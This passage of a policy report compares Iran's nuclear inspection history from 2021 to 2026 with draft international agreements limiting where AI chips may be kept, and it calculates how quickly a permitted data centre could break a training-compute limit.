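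They could try to estimate the number from factory records, purchases of special metals and carbon fibre, and the remains of broken machines, but the result would be a range. If they concluded that Iran had made 5,000 IR-6s since 2021, give or take 10 per cent, Iran could hide 500 machines without contradicting the estimate. On the Institute's output figures, a single hidden cascade of 170 IR-6s could turn 60 per cent uranium into one significant quantity of weapons material in about three weeks. A small error in the count matters much more when the state also has highly enriched uranium.

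If the cameras had sent their recordings to the IAEA in real time, Iran could not have withheld sixteen months of footage. But Iran would first have had to agree to this, and it could still have disconnected the cameras in 2022. Frequent full counts would have given inspectors a more recent starting point, but they still would not have known what happened after they lost access.

### The strikes of June 2025

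On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, which is older than the JCPOA and separate from it. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at sites it had never declared, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA had earlier reported past violations but no evidence of a current secret programme, as summarised in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

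Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the fighting ended on 24 June. The attacks hit seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, including Fordow and both plants at Natanz. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

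The strikes cut Iran's known enrichment capacity more than the deal had. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But nobody outside Iran could say how many centrifuges it had elsewhere, or what had happened to the uranium.

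By the end of July 2025, the IAEA had missed its one-month goal for checking Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). In June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the bombed facilities (IAEA, 2026).

Inspectors have a better chance of accounting for the uranium than for the centrifuges, because they have a recent inventory of the uranium to check against. Finding all 440.9 kilograms would show that none was missing, but if they found only 350, they might not be able to tell whether the rest was buried, lost in the bombing or hidden in another building.

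### The return of UN sanctions

For a few months it seemed inspections might resume. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the strikes had not damaged, at the end of August 2025. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared facility, including the bombed ones.

The European decision to bring back UN sanctions undermined the Cairo agreement. Six older Security Council resolutions took effect again on 28 September, and the agreement stalled, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. On 20 November the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand fuller information and access. Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

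The restored resolutions set a stricter limit than the JCPOA, because they require Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran considers their return invalid. The IAEA could not verify whether Iran was complying, although by late February 2026 inspectors had visited at least once every facility unaffected by the strikes, except a power plant in early construction. The suspension requirement gave other governments less assurance than the JCPOA's cap of 5,060 centrifuges had, because inspectors had been able to count the centrifuges.

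### The Isfahan enrichment plant

On the day of the non-compliance finding, Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access to check the building against its design, and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June 2025, but Israel's attack began that day. The IAEA cancelled the visit, and no inspector has seen the plant.

The IAEA does not know exactly where the enrichment plant is, whether it has ever operated or whether it contains uranium. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), although one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also placed the intended site inside the tunnel complex.

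The location matters because Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in those tunnels. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels and the plant, and offered to begin with the design documents at an office in Tehran. Iran replied only that attacks had hit both. In March Grossi said a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the tunnels.

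Modified Code 3.1, the rule on early notice of new plants, was meant to prevent this situation. It would have given inspectors time to visit before anyone installed centrifuges. But in 2021 Iran went back to the older version of the rule, which requires design information only about 180 days before nuclear material is due to arrive. The IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to do so.

The plant is the clearest case in which keeping the earlier monitoring would have left inspectors better informed. Declaring a site is of little use to inspectors until they have visited it. If they had visited and mapped the plant before the bombing, it would still have been hard to check afterward, but they would have known where it was and how many centrifuges it could hold.

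### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect US-Iranian talks. The IAEA again stopped all its inspections in Iran.

Reports differ on whether this war also damaged nuclear sites. On 2 March Grossi told the board that the agency had no indication so far of any hit on a nuclear installation (IAEA (2026)). The next day, the agency saw on satellite images that the entrance buildings of the large enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged. Iran later reported further attacks on the Natanz site, where satellite images showed damage to other buildings not connected with nuclear work. It also reported attacks at Bushehr, and the agency saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

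Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), an AFP report, says that the war hit nuclear facilities, and Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* says that the attackers targeted the same sites again. The IAEA's evidence supports new damage at Natanz and around Bushehr, but it does not establish that the attacks damaged the underground enrichment halls a second time. The agency's June account of the 2026 attacks mentions no new damage at Fordow. Some of the disagreement may come from the heavy-water production plant at Khondab, which suffered severe damage in late March but which the IAEA does not class as a nuclear facility.

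### The interim memorandum

In mid-June 2026 the presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum had 14 points, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran was to dilute its enriched uranium, the United States was to waive sanctions, and the two sides had 60 days to work out broader agreements.

The United States and Iran disagreed about inspection within days. US Vice President JD Vance said inspectors would visit the bombed sites, and a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry said no visits were scheduled. Grossi agreed with the American reading. He pointed out that the memorandum explicitly put the IAEA in charge of supervising work on the nuclear material, and told reporters, "Obviously, to do that, we will have to inspect", according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will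 visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026).

His reasoning was sound, because nobody can confirm that Iran has diluted its stock without first measuring how much it has. But the memorandum apparently left the dates and places of inspections to be settled later, and the inspections did not happen. In the heavy-water dispute of 2016, vague wording also let each side claim to be right, but inspectors could still measure the heavy water while the parties argued.

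### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. According to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the agency's statute required the board to report Iran after it found the country non-compliant in June 2025, but the board waited more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

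The referral was unlikely to lead to new action, because Russia and China can veto it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which researches how to prevent wars, told AFP the referral was "an exercise in futility". Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iranian and American officials held indirect talks in New York, but diplomacy remained stalled. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

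In its next report, on 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant. It still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but no other facility. The agency proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, which could also build confidence for a wider agreement, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

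### Stonewalling or self-protection

When the board met the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They argued that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from entering the bombed sites and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. They also warned that letting states choose which obligations to meet would harm the whole inspection system.

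Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that Iran should not have to disclose details of its nuclear material while under threat of attack. He suggested that information from inspections could help Iran's enemies plan new strikes, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* from Al-Ahed News, a partisan pro-Iran outlet. Iran would judge each request separately and reconsider which inspectors to admit. Iran's mission in Vienna had argued in September that the safeguards agreement has no rules for applying it during a war.

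Russia and China backed Iran, and the three governments issued a joint statement making full inspections conditional on an end to attacks and threats and on credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

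Iran's fear that inspections would help attackers choose targets is plausible. Attackers already know where Natanz and Fordow are, but inspectors would establish which rooms survived and where the uranium is now. Managed access offers little protection, because inspectors cannot verify a stock without learning its location. The IAEA could restrict who sees that information, but Iran would have to trust the agency to prevent leaks. Refusing access is also risky, because a government that suspects Iran of moving its uranium to a secret plant may see that as a reason to attack.

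The argument does not explain everything that Iran has withheld. Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021, more than four years before the strikes of June 2025, to put pressure on the United States over sanctions. By contrast, inspectors had verified almost all of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent before Israel attacked, and they lost track of it because of the bombing and Iran's later refusal to let them back. Better cameras might have shown the uranium's last location, but they could not have made inspections safe during a war or made Iran reopen the sites afterwards.

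## Draft agreements on where AI chips may be kept, 2023 to 2026

Researchers began drafting international agreements on AI hardware in 2023, four years after the limits on Iran began to fail. The drafts come from independent researchers and advocacy groups, and no government has adopted one. They include declarations and inspections borrowed from arms control, but in most of them the main limit is on the computation used to train a model. Few restrict where chips may be kept, and even fewer limit how many one site may hold.

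### The Miotti and Wasil treaty

In 2023 the AI policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, because better methods let developers build equally capable systems with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites another of their papers, *Taking Control* (October 2023), as an example of scholarly support for a training threshold.

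The treaty's few lines on facilities would require each state to report the amount and location of its "large concentrations of advanced hardware". The reporting system would have to let inspectors check declared facilities and help them detect secret ones. Miotti and Wasil did not say how many chips make a large concentration or how soon a state must report one. They left the inspection procedure and the agency that would enforce the treaty to later negotiations. A state could keep any number of chips anywhere, as long as it reported large concentrations and nobody used the chips for a prohibited system.

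### MIRI's definition of a chip cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published much more detailed rules in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement with a commentary on each article. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its Executive Council, and a technical body would run the monitoring.

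MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. The upper threshold is the number Miotti and Wasil chose, although they counted 32-bit operations and MIRI counts 16-bit ones.

MIRI's rules on location apply to any "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A set also qualifies if the chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, the amount that 16 H100s have. Chips belong to the same set if they meet any one of these conditions:

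- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total.
- Their operator has networked them to work on a job together.

Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building, even if no cable connects them. Two such servers do not, because they hold exactly 16 H100s and a covered cluster must exceed that. A single newer cabinet with 72 chips qualifies. The network conditions cover chips that an operator spreads over several buildings and links together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits a second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so home computers would not count as a cluster merely because they are online. They added the memory test to prevent illegal training spread across many small groups of chips.

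The threshold of 16 is a compromise, because a lower one would be safer but harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals, and Scher and colleagues estimate that those chips would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. They think authorities could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They concede that even a threshold of 16 will be challenging to enforce, and that the technical body might still have to lower it to 8.

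The threshold sets the size at which a state must declare a cluster, much as the CWC requires declarations from research laboratories only if they make more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year. Once a state has declared a facility, Article V of MIRI's draft allows the facility to hold any number of chips.

### Consolidation, transfers and destruction

Under Article V, states would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. By the same deadline, they would have to file a register giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

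Under consolidation, most large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, as long as their owners accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could locate the large sites within days or weeks. Moving the chips could take longer because the receiving facilities might need more space and power, so 120 days may not be enough for a country with many small clusters.

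The paper also discusses a staged version, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. That would suit inspectors who are still learning to find smaller sites, but it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide them.

The draft sets no maximum number of declared facilities, but it forbids states from spreading chips over more places than inspectors can monitor. The technical body can order a state to consolidate further. Inspectors must also be able to reach the chips. For example, the draft suggests that every site be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

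A state would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips within the country or abroad. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission.

These rules address a problem inspectors had in Iran, where they lost count of the centrifuges once they could no longer follow production. In MIRI's draft, the register gives the starting number of chips, destruction certificates record how many to subtract, and Article VI adds monitoring of chip factories. But the draft does not require states to destroy surplus chips. A state could keep them in a declared facility, as Iran kept its IR-2m centrifuges in monitored storage, and install them if it left the agreement.

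The draft controls AI chips, so inspectors would have no interest in a data centre without them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had argued for this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They considered a rule requiring states to declare every data centre above about 5 megawatts, and found that it would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some of them running classified government networks. They cited an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power use, so inspectors would spend much of their time in buildings with no AI chips.

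### The precedents behind Article V

Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for those weapons and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. The treaty also banned keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with civilian rockets. For the same reason, MIRI's draft asks states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers in declared facilities.

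Their other examples are the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states declared under the CWC and the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. Both support the claim that governments will declare sensitive sites and admit inspectors, but they are weaker precedents for concentrating an activity that is meant to continue. States had to destroy the chemical weapons plants or convert them to other uses, and ordinary IAEA safeguards do not limit the location, number or size of nuclear facilities.

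The CWC's single small-scale facility would have been a closer precedent because it confines a permitted activity to very few places for as long as the treaty lasts, but Scher and colleagues do not cite it when discussing consolidation. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that it will work for AI.

Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents but no memory test. It requires states to let inspectors observe chip transfers but does not let inspectors veto them. Although a note to its Article V describes the JCPOA, the Iran nuclear deal, this version also sets no maximum size for a declared facility.

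### Proposals for a ceiling on computing speed

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Only MIRI's would consolidate chips into monitored facilities. Two others, one by Miotti and several co-authors and one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, set a strict ceiling on computing speed, which is the kind of number a site cap would need. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, so the ceilings convert easily:

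| Proposal | Licence needed above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and co-authors, *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^17 FLOP a second, or about 100 H100-equivalents | 10^19 FLOP a second, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP a second, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10^20 FLOP a second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents |

These figures are from Koopmanschap and Barten, who do not specify in their table whether each ceiling applies to a building, a network of chips or a single AI system. If Miotti's ceiling applied to a whole data centre, it would cap each site at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would have been severe even two years ago. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, the largest AI data centre had about 80,000 in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and the record has doubled about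 every seven months.

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would agree limits on computation with its member states, and those limits would then have legal force in each country. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* applies a limit of 10^20 FLOP a second to the rate of computation behind an AI model's outputs, not to a site's total computing capacity. An operator could therefore fill one building with a million chips and run many models, as long as no single model exceeded the limit.

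Aguirre's proposal comes closer to a limit on sites. Manufacturers would build chips that can connect only to other chips on an approved list. Whoever controlled the lists could cap the size of any group of chips that work together, but Aguirre does not suggest a maximum size.

A cap could also apply to owners. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a maximum number of chips per organisation but rejects it as suboptimal. Its author would instead base limits on how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. American negotiators similarly worked back from a 12-month breakout time to the number of centrifuges at Natanz.

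No published proposal appears to use Natanz, Fordow or the single small-scale facility as a precedent for capping the size of an AI site. The closest drafts use declaration and inspection methods from arms control, but base their numbers on the computing needs of AI.

### The drafts beside the older agreements

The table compares the two draft treaties with the JCPOA and the CWC on the five kinds of limit from the start of the report. The entry on better AI chips comes from the version of MIRI's draft on the book's website.

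| Kind of limit | JCPOA | CWC, Schedule 1 | Miotti and Wasil | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Enrichment at Natanz only | One small-scale facility, plus listed exceptions | None | No fixed number, but the technical body can order consolidation |
| Capacity at a site | 5,060 centrifuges | Vessels of up to 100 litres, with a 500-litre total for those above 5 litres | None | None at declared sites; 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere |
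| Quality of equipment | First-generation centrifuges only | No continuous production lines | None | Restrictions on research into better AI chips |
| Stock of product | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride | One tonne per state | No possession of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP | None on existing models |
| Activity allowed | No enrichment at Fordow | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective work | No development or use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP | No training above 10^24 FLOP |

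Miotti and Wasil's ban on possessing certain models is the closest either draft comes to a limit on stock. It would be very hard to apply now because, according to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and released the weights of many of them. MIRI's draft therefore allows people to keep using existing models and forbids only large modifications, limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP.

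The new drafts differ most from the old agreements on how much capacity a site may hold. MIRI's draft allows any number of chips at a declared site, provided inspectors can confirm that the chips do no prohibited work. If inspectors cannot confirm this, the operator must switch the chips off.

### Concentration or dispersal

The JCPOA and the CWC kept a dangerous activity in very few places and also limited the equipment in those places. MIRI's Article V concentrates AI chips too, but without a maximum size for each site. A site cap with no other rule would have the opposite effect, because an operator with more chips than the cap allowed would have to open more sites. The smallest possible number of sites is easy to calculate:

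number of sites = total computing capacity ÷ site cap

Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each counted as one H100-equivalent, a cap of 100,000 per site would require at least 202 sites, a cap of 10,000 at least 2,020, and a cap of 1,000 at least 20,200. Many newer chips are more powerful than an H100, so more sites would be needed. By comparison, the IAEA monitors a little over 700 nuclear facilities, and the OPCW has 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities to inspect.

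The older agreements could allow only a few sites, each with low capacity, because they permitted so little in total, whereas AI has enormous civilian use. An agreement that allowed 100 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each would permit a million H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent of the world's total, and owners would have to shut down the rest. Drafters who want to keep most AI services running therefore have to choose between a few large sites and many small ones.

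The main argument for concentrating chips is that it makes them easier to inspect and control. A team can watch one site of 100,000 chips more cheaply than a hundred sites of 1,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Scher and colleagues add that if a state broke the agreement, other governments could more easily monitor and disable its chips if they were concentrated. They think this prospect would deter states from breaking it.

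A hostile government could also use the register of AI facilities to choose targets in the host country. Iran has cited a similar fear to justify keeping inspectors away from its bombed plants. A government that feared attack might put its largest data centre underground, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow, which would make the site harder to disable.

Concentration also leaves a very large capacity in one place if a government decides to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this makes breakout too fast. They note that if states dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would also end useful services, and because they expect strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement to be enough. The Iranian record gives some support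 to relying on verification but little to relying on political will, since inspectors measured Iran's open breaches but other governments took years to respond.

A site cap would limit the damage if inspection or enforcement failed. A government that seized one capped data centre, or an operator who deceived inspectors there, would control only a small share of the country's chips. Epoch AI notes that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models, so a low cap would force anyone attempting a very large training run to link several sites or wait much longer for the run to finish. Without a rule like MIRI's network test, a company could evade the cap by dividing one large data centre into ten neighbouring "sites" and joining them with fast cables.

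Dispersal would make secret sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably pick out data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because other buildings of that size rarely need such large cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the coolers look like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. A cap of 1,000 per site would therefore leave a country with many legal sites that look much like any illegal ones. The satellite estimate comes from a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

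A cap on chips per site would probably have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two to keep the same capability out of reach. After two years, operators would need nine times as many sites for the same chips.

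Limiting the connections between chips might combine some advantages of both approaches. An operator could keep 100,000 chips in one inspected building but divide them into groups of 1,000 that exchange data too slowly to train a large model together. Aguirre's approved lists could enforce this division. MIRI's draft lets the technical body restrict the speed of links between chips but gives no figure.

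Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that restricting data traffic within data centres would force anyone secretly training a model about ten times the size of today's largest to use at least 350 times as many chips, or take 350 times as long. The company has a commercial interest in the method, and the estimate depends on current training methods. The limit would also last only while the equipment enforcing it stayed in place. If that equipment were ordinary switches and cables, a government that had expelled inspectors could replace the equipment and use the site's full capacity, much as Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow with centrifuges it had been allowed to keep.

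## How quickly a permitted AI site could break its limit

A government that decided to break an AI agreement would already have the chips, the power supply and probably some trained models in its permitted data centres. The time it would need for a forbidden training run depends on the size of the run and the speed of the site:

time in seconds = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP a second per chip × utilisation)

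Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from one another. A chip's speed also depends on the number format it uses. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of training.

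Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". Using 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's 16-bit speed and 50 per cent utilisation halves it again, so each chip delivers about 10^15 FLOP a second. Their draft agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer could not get under a threshold by using less precise numbers.

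### From two years to three hours

The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which a training run needs approval, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for prohibition. A two-year run would be unprecedented, and MIRI suggests in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that someone might detect it in that time.

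A site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. It would need about two months to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. The table uses the same assumptions and adds two sizes in between.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
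| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 2 months |

The shortest times in the table are underestimates, because a small training job does not divide well among 100,000 chips, which would spend most of their time waiting for one another. But even at 5 per cent utilisation, the largest site would reach 10^24 FLOP in just over a day. The operator would also need training data and tested software, but a government could prepare these elsewhere before breaking the limit.

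Finishing a run of 10^24 FLOP also differs from having enough uranium for a bomb. A government that finished such a run in an afternoon would have broken the agreement without necessarily gaining anything dangerous. Developers have already trained dozens of larger models, and a run of this size costs only around a million dollars. MIRI set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take.

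If drafters worked back from a breakout time of 12 months, as American negotiators did for Natanz, the cap on each site would depend heavily on the training run they feared. A site could have only about 32 H100s if that run took 10^24 FLOP, but about 16,000 if it took 5 × 10^26.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals and found that four prohibit training above a stated size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Miotti's *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, and both also cap computing speed. If those caps applied to whole sites, a site at Miotti's cap of about 10,000 H100-equivalents would need just over three years to reach the training limit, and one at Aguirre's cap of 100,000 would need about four months.

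A site cap can therefore give months or years of warning, as the cap at Natanz did, but only of very large training runs and only if operators cannot link capped sites together.

### Switching from inference to training

A rule that allowed only inference at a large site would resemble the JCPOA's ban on enrichment at Fordow. Iran had to reinstall equipment and bring in uranium before it could enrich there again, whereas operators of many data centres would only have to load different software to start training.

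DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has described switching servers between inference and training every day. According to an overview of its service that the cloud company Atlas Cloud republished, DeepSeek ran its models on Nvidia H800s, close relatives of the H100. It used all available servers for inference during the daytime peak and moved some to research and training at night. The overview covers one company in early 2025, but it shows that switching can be routine.

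A site with slow links between its servers would take longer to convert, because the operator might have to install a faster network before training a large model there. But new methods let widely separated chips train a model together while exchanging less data, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these methods could make limits on the links ineffective.

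If a site already has a fast network, a government could finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. MIRI's draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site after the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the prohibited amount. At Natanz, by contrast, inspectors could have taken two weeks to notice a breach, and diplomats would still have had most of a year to respond.

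An agreement that permits large sites therefore needs inspectors or instruments at each site all the time, rather than occasional visits. It also needs a way to stop the chips quickly. MIRI's draft requires continuous monitoring for this reason. The alternative is to cap each site at so few chips that a forbidden training run would be slow. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, that means a few dozen chips.

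Stopping the chips is harder when the host government itself breaks the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power as a reliable last resort, but their analysis ends when someone detects the violation and does not cover how other governments would respond. Foreign inspectors could report the breach but could not force the host to turn off the power.

Scher and colleagues mention several ways to take the decision away from the host, though their draft requires none of them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval. Or states could keep their most important sites in third countries, which could seize the equipment if a state withdrew.

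Expiring approvals would cap how much computing a government could do after expelling inspectors. If each approval lasted a week, 100,000 H100s could perform at most about 6 × 10^25 FLOP before they stopped. That is 60 times MIRI's limit but only about an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4. The cap would hold only if the government could not remove or bypass the locks.

The draft relies on a long exit period. A state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its covered chips during that time. A government willing to break the training limit may ignore this rule too, so the rule would be most useful against a state that leaves openly, as the United States left the JCPOA.

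### Dangerous steps that need no long training run

The formula measures only training, which may not be the dangerous step. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, contrasts the breakout time of around a year under the JCPOA with AI, where he argues it could take hours, minutes or even seconds "for some very specific but important change to occur". For example, he thinks outsiders might struggle to tell whether a company had disabled a safety feature because it was slowing down an effort to automate AI research.

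Brundage calls breakout this fast plausible but not self-evident, and he says the most dangerous activities may turn out to take months or more. The table gives some support to both possibilities, with times from minutes to years depending on the site and the run. His shortest times would apply to a change in software or settings, which any limit on the number of chips could do little to slow.

Further training of an existing model, called post-training, falls between these cases. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 17 minutes. A site that runs finished models always has a model to train further, much as a stock of enriched uranium gives a centrifuge plant a head start.

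If inference itself is dangerous, the operator does not have to switch to training to create a risk. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. They based their agreement on controlling training and warned that more capable models would require controls on inference as well. Developers have since released much stronger models, so drafters would have to reassess whether inference needs controls.

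*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a related problem with inference-only sites. Monitors can currently tell training from inference because the two use chips differently, but this may become harder as developers use more inference to improve results and get more from small amounts of further training. The paper concludes that the distinction "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary".

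### Why a fixed cap weakens over time

A cap on the number of chips, like a cap on the number of centrifuges, would weaken as the machines improved. If each chip were twice as fast as an H100, a site with 10,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours instead of 28.

A cap in H100-equivalents largely avoids this, if drafters can compare different chips. MIRI's draft scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 with 16-bit numbers. It gets the same score with 8-bit numbers, which are half as long but which it processes twice as fast. The score leaves out memory, so two sites with the same total may not be equally good at training, but Scher and colleagues consider speed more important.

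Better training methods are a harder problem because they reduce the computation a model needs. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, since one significant quantity will still take about 5,000 SWU in 2040, however good the centrifuges are.

The usual estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the requirement halves about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months is equivalent to a yearly fall of 1.8 to 5.3 times. To offset two years of this progress, a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 3,000 at the slow end of that range and about 360 at the fast end. MIRI says the trend is much faster in newer data.

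Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could make a cap much too high before anyone had time to revise it.

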